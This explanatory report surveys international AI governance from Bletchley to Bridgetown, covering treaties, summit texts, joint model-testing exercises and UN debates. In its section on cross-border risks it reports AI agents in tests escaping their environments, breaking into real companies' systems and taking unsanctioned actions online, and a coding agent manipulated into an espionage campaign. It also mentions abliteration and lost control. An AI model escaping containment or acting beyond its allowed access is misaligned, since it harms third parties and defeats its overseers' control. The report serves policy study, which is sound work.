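# International coordination on AI governance: summits, multilateral talks and the conditions for widespread compliance

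## Who negotiates AI rules, and what they can agree to

Governments coordinate internationally on AI governance to set common rules for artificial intelligence and make sure they are followed. They do this at summits, in the United Nations, in small groups and in bilateral talks. Political scientists call coordination multilateral when it involves three or more states and follows general principles of conduct, a definition that Natorski (2025) takes from John Ruggie in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Companies, researchers and campaign groups attend many of the same meetings. Natorski argues that governments still have the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation, though only a few of them take part continuously in the most important AI forums.

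Much of the recent negotiation concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can perform a wide range of tasks instead of just one, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, which summarises an expert review of the models' capabilities and risks. A rule tied to a fixed measure becomes outdated as the frontier advances. For instance, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that models would keep improving under a cap on the computing power used in training, because training data and algorithms also improve.

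### Why one state's rules do not contain the risks

A government can license, inspect and fine the developers on its own territory. It has much less hold over what crosses the border.

AI models cross national borders easily. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, alter and run the model, and the developer's home government cannot recall the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one such open-weight model, Kimi K3, which British and American government testers assessed together. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) notes in its summary of the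 safety report that misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace.

Chips also cross borders, sometimes in violation of the exporting country's law. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. The figure is an inference from trade statistics, not a count of seized goods. Attacks can cross borders without any shipment. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group had manipulated its coding agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski add that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

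Several accidents also occurred during AI testing in 2026. In July OpenAI (2026) reported that models being tested for hacking ability had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to outside systems during tests. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, and Meta had a similar case, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. When the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested American models, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour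 outside testing.

These incidents support the case for international rules less than some of the coverage suggested. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the Hugging Face case as a failure of containment, which any organisation can practise on its own infrastructure without a treaty. The developer and the victim were both American, so one government could have regulated the whole affair. The incidents do expose a gap in information, though. Google's case became public four months after it happened, and Anthropic found one of its four, dating from January, only in August. The outside contractor that ran Google's test told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind incidents with other companies' models. A foreign government would have had no assured way to learn about any of this, even with its own firms among the victims. The incidents are therefore a good argument for common test standards and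 shared incident reports, but a weaker one for joint limits on development.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers made a broader appeal that September in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Citing AI systems that gained access to real-world systems, they asked for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, which means gathering and checking evidence that parties are keeping an agreement.

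### Whose consent matters

No American or Chinese leader was among the 22 names, though the United States and China have most of what an agreement on frontier AI would govern. They hold 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run it, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The data are from June 2025, so the share may have changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which ranked third. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies alone held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

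Decisions by a country that produces AI models can also affect users everywhere. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

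Dependent states can still bargain with their markets, their place in the supply chain, or their skill in evaluating models, which is scarce. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign providers if their systems' results affect people in the EU, so a company that wants European customers has to take account of it. Stanford HAI reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, can fully control all the inputs that frontier AI needs. Britain makes few notable models but tests other countries' models through AISI, and American government testers worked with AISI on Kimi K3.

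Finally, an agreement's legitimacy depends on who takes part. Two governments can make a deal between themselves, but they cannot easily present it as a global rule, and they may need other states to refuse to host developers who want to avoid it. The signatories of the September call came from Europe, Africa, Asia, the Gulf, North America and Australia. This range gives the call a legitimacy that a statement by two rivals would lack, though its commitments cover only a small part of the world's frontier computing power.

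### The ladder of commitments

Governments and companies can commit themselves in several ways, and it helps to arrange these as a ladder that rises, roughly, in legal force.

At the bottom is the declaration, a political statement that signatories support but that does not bind them in law. The September call is one, and so are the statements that governments issue at the AI summits. Recommendations by international organisations have the same legal standing, with more procedure behind them. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics has the support of 193 countries and binds none of them, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*

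A company pledge is a promise by a developer, usually about its own conduct. The International AI Safety Report 2026 counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Most of these measures are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own framework.

A technical standard turns a general aim into a procedure that different organisations can follow in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Following it is voluntary unless a customer, regulator or law requires it.

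Domestic law binds the people and firms under a state's authority. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, counts as domestic law here even though 27 countries share it, because it binds companies directly without each national parliament having to pass its own law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that a 2026 regulation revised parts of the Act's timetable, which shows that binding law can change. Britain, by contrast, asks its existing regulators to apply five broad principles within their current powers.

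Treaties rank highest among the agreements states can make because they bind states to one another. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024, but no signatory had ratified it as of March 2026, according to Golpayegani and colleagues.

This ladder ranks rules only by their legal force, so a company pledge can contain stricter commitments than a treaty. A rule doesn't have to pass through each level in turn, but some rules do gain legal force over time. IISD notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary risk-management practices into legal requirements.

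### The life of a treaty

Delegates negotiating a treaty settle what it covers, who monitors whose compliance, and how many states must accept it before it takes effect. A government may negotiate for years and then decline to sign.

By signing a treaty, a state approves the text and, for most treaties, signals that it intends to be bound later. It does not yet have to carry the treaty out, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, requires it meanwhile to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state formally accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, often after its legislature approves. Many signed treaties wait a long time for ratification, and some are never ratified.

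A treaty begins to bind its parties when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. States that signed but did not ratify are not bound by it. Governments then implement the treaty by passing laws, funding agencies and filing reports. This stage matters unusually much for AI because treaties mostly address governments, while industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. A treaty on frontier AI would change little until each government had imposed its terms on the companies concerned.

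Some parties eventually withdraw. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. Finke thinks a state could meet that test for a frontier AI agreement if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members.

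Exit clauses do not prevent every dispute over withdrawal. North Korea announced that it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but according to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Many treaties require notice of withdrawal so that the other parties have time to react. Finke proposes four months' notice for an agreement that caps training compute, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. Most of the 86 agreements Finke uses for comparison have longer notice periods.

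### Participation, adoption, compliance, depth and effect

News reports often say that countries have "agreed on AI", which can mean any of five things. Participation is taking part in the talks. Adoption is a state accepting a rule by signing, ratifying or legislating. Compliance is conduct that matches what the rule requires. Depth is how much the rule requires a state to change what it would otherwise have done. Effect is the difference the rule makes to conduct and then to the world.

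A hypothetical example shows how the last three differ. Suppose that, without a rule, a country's developers would send 60 per cent of their new frontier models to outside testers before release. Call that share *b*, the share the rule requires *r*, and the share the developers actually send *a*.

- Depth is *r* − *b*, or zero if the rule asks for less than *b*.
- The country complies if *a* is at least *r*.
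- The effect on conduct is *a* − *b*.

If a rule requires 50 per cent, the state complies fully, but *a* stays at 60 and the rule changes nothing. If a rule requires 100 per cent and the state raises testing to 80, it breaches the rule but tests 20 points more than it would have otherwise. Whether the extra tests prevent any harm depends on how good they are. Every claim about depth or effect rests on an estimate of *b*, because nobody observes what a state would have done without the rule.

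The hardest case for these distinctions is a state that signs a declaration calling only for what it already does. Suppose a government that runs a testing institute signs a declaration urging governments to test frontier models. It has participated, adopted the declaration and complied from the first day. For this state, the declaration's depth and its effect on the state's own conduct both appear to be zero.

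That verdict is right on the day of signing but may not last, because the baseline is what the state would do without the declaration, not what it did last year. If a later government wanted to close the institute but kept it open because of the signature, the declaration would have an effect years after it was signed. Depth also varies between signatories, because the same commitment may require no change from a country with a testing institute and a good deal from a country without one. The signature may also influence other governments by shaping what conduct they expect, although a promise to do what a government would do anyway is poor evidence of how it would behave under a rule that required it to change.

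The September call mixes these cases. The EU would have to do little new to follow the passage on testing, because its AI Act already puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It would have to do more to follow the passage on a possible international institution. The call also urges governments to "further develop and coordinate common standards" but sets no date or minimum. It is hard to name anything a signatory could do next year that would plainly breach this wording, so it is also hard to say what would count as compliance.

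## How a summit can lead to a shared standard

The September call is loosely worded, as the agreements leaders sign at summits usually are. Summits rarely produce a shared standard, meaning a common rule, test or reporting format that several states or companies apply in the same way. At best, they produce something that makes a standard easier to write, and other people then have to write it.

### What a summit can produce

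A summit's date is useful because it sets a deadline. Officials who could argue over a paragraph for months have to settle it before their leaders arrive. The deadline can also prompt companies to act. Before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, as a minister told UK Parliament. But the fastest way to finish a text on time is to cut whatever delegates still dispute. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, who complained that risks from child safety to loss of control came up urgently in the corridors of the February 2026 summit but never reached the official outcome.

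A summit text also gives states a common point of reference. Suppose five governments each want developers to report serious incidents, and each would accept any of several definitions of "serious". If they draft separately, they will probably end up with five definitions. A declaration that names one can lead them all to use it, even if it isn't binding. Later texts build on earlier ones. The Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, lists five earlier processes as its groundwork in the version the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

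Leaders and executives also make promises at summits, and journalists, legislators and rivals can cite those promises later. Outside researchers have done so with the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. This works only if the wording is specific enough for someone to point to a breach.

The new bodies a summit creates tend to outlast its other results. An institute has staff, a budget and a reason to keep producing work, whoever is in office. Britain launched the first national AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the report grew into the International AI Safety Report.

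### From declaration to working rule

A summit declaration might call on governments to test whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories first need to agree on what counts as a frontier model, an attack and a success. Scientists then assess which abilities matter and how good the evidence is. Testers have to agree on a test, including the tasks, the number of attempts and who grades the answers. A technical standard puts that procedure in writing so that laboratories in Nairobi and London get comparable results from the same model. It may also set a pass mark. Finally, somebody with power over developers has to use the standard. A legislature can write it into law, a ministry can require suppliers to follow it, or a regulator can make it a condition of selling in the country.

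The steps can come in a different order. The EU legislated first and left much of the testing method for later. But lawmakers who skip a step usually have to complete it later, because a regulator cannot enforce a test that two laboratories run differently.

Through the AI summits, governments have completed the first three steps, with gaps, but have mostly stalled at the fourth. They now agree on a fair amount about how to measure a model, but not on what result would be unacceptable. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that ministers in Seoul promised to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop compatible testing regimes. Two and a half years later, the newest declaration still contained no shared risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

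A plausible reason for stopping there is that governments can easily accept a common method, because they can still decide what to do about the results. Agreeing to a threshold would mean deciding in advance when to restrain one of their own companies.

### The summits from Bletchley to Geneva

| Text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
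| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | Declined | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | Did not sign | Did not sign |

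The countries attending the Bletchley summit agreed on what the UK government (2023) called a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The agreement's main achievement was that both the United States and China signed it, though it committed them to little. The international report on AI safety and the British AI safety institute outlasted the summit, as did the practice of naming the next hosts before a summit ends.

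The Seoul summit produced more text but had fewer signatories. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three outcome documents: the leaders' declaration, its annex and a ministerial statement. The leaders' group was a small set of American allies and partners, listed in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024). The ministers' group was broader, and *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among its members. The ministers' promise about thresholds has produced no visible results, but the annex led to a network of national institutes that is still operating.

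At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and India signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government wanted more practical detail on global governance and more on national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against heavy regulation. Nolan reports that some policymakers at the New Delhi summit a year later thought the Paris summit had begun the series' shift from governance towards commerce.

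The New Delhi summit attracted the most signatories. On the day the declaration came out, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed. The list later published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, including Russia and Iran, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. So many could sign because the declaration asks little of them. The only commitment they state is to advance their shared aspirations. They "take note" of seven initiatives and guidance documents, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk" and "safety" do not appear.

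The companies at New Delhi promised slightly more, agreeing to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Meanwhile, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI and invited other countries to build on American technology instead. His government still signed the declaration, which suggests that it saw no conflict between the declaration and its opposition to centralised oversight.

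The United States and China have both signed two summit texts, at Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither text required them to change anything. But low demands do not guarantee a signature, since the United States refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which was also undemanding.

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. A Swiss minister has asked for a process that gives non-governmental participants a real role (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The government outlined its broad plans for the summit in August (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026).

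### What became of the Seoul annex

The annex to the Seoul Declaration was a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and it led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States; China is not a member. Kenya belongs although it signed only the ministerial statement. Germany and Italy signed the leaders' declaration but are not individual members.

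The members have published three joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024 led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, they tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed why the results differed. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* presents lessons about method as its main findings. In the second exercise, members studied whether test results change with the language of the test, and how automatic graders compare with human ones. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which members released for the Paris summit.

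The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and dealt with AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. In the strand led by Singapore, members gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages to see whether the agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Two other models judged the results, and people who knew the languages checked those judgments.

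The agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tests. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. The best results in the earlier exercise, which used conversations instead of agent tasks, were about 99 per cent. UK AISI warns that the models, topics and amounts of data differed between the two exercises, so the drop is only a hint that safeguards work less well when a model acts as an agent.

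The disagreement between graders matters more for anyone writing a standard. The two judge models differed from the human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. For most languages the judges were too lenient, so their errors would not cancel out over many tests. If a regulator set a pass mark of 50 per cent, a model could pass or fail depending on who graded it.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand, in which British, Australian and EU testers ran two models on the same public hacking tests. They began from identical settings (ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes. One model got worse as the testers increased the randomness of its answers, and the other hardly changed. The testers also found faults in the test machines on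 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the equipment may have caused some of the failures. These are modest findings from two models, but anyone writing a testing procedure has to settle such details.

A common test is more useful to a state that can run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of all three exercises to identify what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but the records show no Kenyan institute running a model in any of the three. They show no Canadian institute running one either, so national income alone does not explain the pattern. Automatic grading in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and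 no Indian institute supported the work in Telugu or Hindi.

Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, and want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand. They relied on published documents, so they can't tell whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. The finding still matters to whether a standard would spread, because a government that can't repeat a test has to trust the government that ran it.

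The United States did not take part in the third exercise. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the network's mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and its name no longer includes "safety". Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after July 2025.

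The members began writing guidance instead. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agree on, such as stating an evaluation's purpose before running it and reporting enough detail for others to repeat it. It also lists five open questions, including whether tests should start from a theory of how harm would occur and how far testers should share a report template.

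In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It gives outside testers guidance on choosing existing tests, drawing out a model's full ability, and scoring models consistently. Much of it builds on guidance from the American standards agency, NIST, so American methods influence the network even though the United States missed the last exercise. The document's link to law is weaker. According to a footnote, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so a developer following the code could find the network's advice useful but is not obliged to use it.

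The document leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. The members have therefore agreed on how to run the simplest type of test but put off the types that bear most directly on misuse and loss of control. They have also put off deciding what score would be worrying. They plan to take up agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

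### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. France had not joined the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted at the time, but the text from the Paris meeting cites that call.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Dutch government's version of 10 November names nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese developer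 Sakana AI appears only on the first list.

The Call is not legally binding, but its verbs still matter. Signatories that promise only to "recognize" the importance of doing something can fail to do it without breaking their promise.

In the first of three commitments, governments, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository. This promise is firm, but it raises the question of report templates, which the measurement network left open. The wording is weaker on the details, where common technical standards "would" support the framework, the repository "could" include test protocols, and the signatories only "recognize" the role that NAAIMES can play.

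The second commitment, on responsibility, contains the strictest-sounding line in the text. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", meaning standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The EU's AI Act provides some of these in France, Finland and the Netherlands, but the line requires nothing in countries that have no such standards.

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment may be the most demanding in the Call, because it covers models the public never sees and isn't limited to "where appropriate". The commitment to support independent evaluation applies only where appropriate and proportionate, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements",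 so a company could meet it without changing what it already does.

The rest of the second commitment is even weaker. Governments "recognize" that the law should settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, which is altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They also "recognize" the importance of monitoring and internal testing, but commit only to "working on" a clear governance structure.

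In the third commitment, on information sharing and early warning, governments make one firm promise, which is to offer whistleblowers confidential channels they can use without fear of retaliation. On incident reports, they only "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. That is a weak response after a year in which one company's break-ins took four months to become public, because late disclosure is the problem a shared reporting rule could most easily address. The French and Dutch versions also list "verification" as an urgent priority, while the Canadian version lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but none of the three commitments specifies who would verify what.

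CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call lacks the means to enforce its commitments, Stanciuc reports. Much in the text supports this objection. It sets no dates or penalties, and no body has the job of checking whether signatories keep their promises. Without shared risk limits, a developer could test a model, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

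The main argument for the Call is that companies signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did so although the US government did not, so the text reaches some of the most advanced American development, which nine governments could not have done alone. Outsiders can also ask a signatory today whether it can shut down a model during training, and a bad answer would be embarrassing. Some signatories can also take the text further. Britain, for example, wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

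CeSIA's charge is fair, since the text of the Call cannot force anyone to act. It is less damaging if the Call is seen as an early step towards a standard, to be judged by whether the common format and the repository exist in a year. The signatories set no date for either, so they gave up the deadline, which is a summit's most useful tool.

### Bridgetown and the one-year request

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, tried to provide one. Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 delegates attended from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua.

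Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted a shared understanding of new risks, common terms, comparable evaluations, and lessons from serious incidents and near misses, all of which are early steps towards a standard. He said that no single model would suit every country, which leaves room for states to apply a framework differently.

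The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, has a different emphasis, urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

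The joint testing exercises support Mottley's argument, though critics could dismiss it as a development agenda with a safety label. Kenya's institute contributed good test material but depended on others to run it. With its own chips and staff, an institute could check a foreign developer's claims, and its government would have better grounds for adopting a standard that relies on such checks. Shared chips would not be enough, however, because testers also need access to the models, which developers or their home governments would have to grant.

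At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But a secretary-general can only ask member states to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) points out. His request will have little influence unless his successor takes it up. The year that Guterres asked for runs to November 2027, so the Geneva summit in June is the obvious place for governments to present a first draft, if they have one.

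## Global forums, small groups and US–China talks

Guterres made his request to all 193 UN member states. Governments also discuss frontier AI in groups of seven to a few dozen states, and the United States and China talk directly. A forum's membership and decision-making rules limit how much it can ask of anyone.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Main result on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
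| UN General Assembly | All 193 member states | Majority vote or consensus; its resolutions on AI do not bind | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Nine votes and no veto; it can bind all UN members | A briefing by experts and company heads |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Non-binding principles on innovation |
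| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU | Consensus | A voluntary code for developers |
| San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | Each government chooses whether to sign | Five working groups on supply chains |
| US–China talks | Two states | Both must agree | A planned channel for AI incidents |

### Breadth against depth

The main advantage of a large forum is legitimacy, because a government that took part in negotiating a rule cannot easily dismiss it as a rival's project. However, the rules are usually weaker. If every member must consent, a rule can only be as strict as the least willing member will accept.

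Suppose developers release 100 frontier models a year and, without a rule, send none to outside testers. Country A produces 50 of the models and would accept a rule that requires testing up to 20 per cent. Country B produces 30 and would accept up to 40 per cent. Eight other countries produce the remaining 20 and would accept a rule that requires testing every model.

- If all ten countries agree, the rule can require 20 per cent, and developers test 20 models.
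- If A stays out, the others can agree on 40 per cent, and developers test 20 of their 50 models.
- If only the eight agree, developers test all 20 of theirs.

These invented figures are chosen so that the smaller groups, which write stricter rules, lose as much in coverage as they gain in depth. The example also assumes that no developer relocates. If the developers of five models moved from the eight countries to A to avoid the tests, the strictest rule would cover only 15 models.

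The usual objection to small groups is that risky work can move to the states they leave out. Computing work certainly can, since a company that cannot buy a chip at home may be able to rent one abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. But this evidence concerns export controls, which can shut a company out of a market altogether. A testing rule is much less burdensome, so fewer developers might move to escape it.

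A small group can also discourage such moves if it controls something outsiders need, such as a large market or the machines that make chips. It can start with strict terms and admit new members on those terms, whereas a wide forum that starts with weak terms has to persuade everyone to tighten them. The risk is that outsiders develop their own supply of what the group controls. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

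Much depends on whether the agreement can work without the least willing state. A country with no large data centres can stay outside a testing rule with little harm to the others, at least until somebody builds one there. But a forum that leaves out either the United States or China loses most of its coverage.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly designed its two AI bodies for broad participation. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policies. The dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so delegations don't have to agree on a text. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

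Governments held the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, alongside AI for Good, a UN technology summit that drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). The next is due in New York in 2027. The panel may be useful even though the forum requires little of its members. Governments that disagree about rules could argue from the same evidence, and they would find it harder to dismiss a finding by experts from every region as a rival's propaganda.

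The Security Council has far more legal power and far fewer members. On 23 September 2026, France convened a high-level meeting there on AI and international security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what the four outside speakers proposed.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

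Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for assessing frontier models' capabilities and risks. He also asked for fast systems to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep them safe. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes him saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

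Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also called for common standards for testing misuse and loss of control, and for a way to notify other states of incidents that matter to global security. The biological weapons ban would require little new from most governments, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons however a state develops them. It would require more if governments also had to make developers block such uses.

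Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. OpenAI's models had broken into his company in July. Delangue thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI to widen access.

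None of the three executives was neutral, since Hugging Face makes its money from open models and large developers can meet a demanding common standard more easily than small ones can. Still, all four speakers wanted better incident reporting. Incident reporting is a promising subject for a first global rule because states could share information about accidents without agreeing on when to stop a company's work.

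### What governments want

The United States rejected the speakers' appeals. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He instead offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported. Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Anyone who accepts this argument will see a global slowdown in development as itself dangerous. The United States objects mainly to global institutions and constraints on developers, since it has promoted supply-chain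 agreements with its partners and agreed to exchange information with China.

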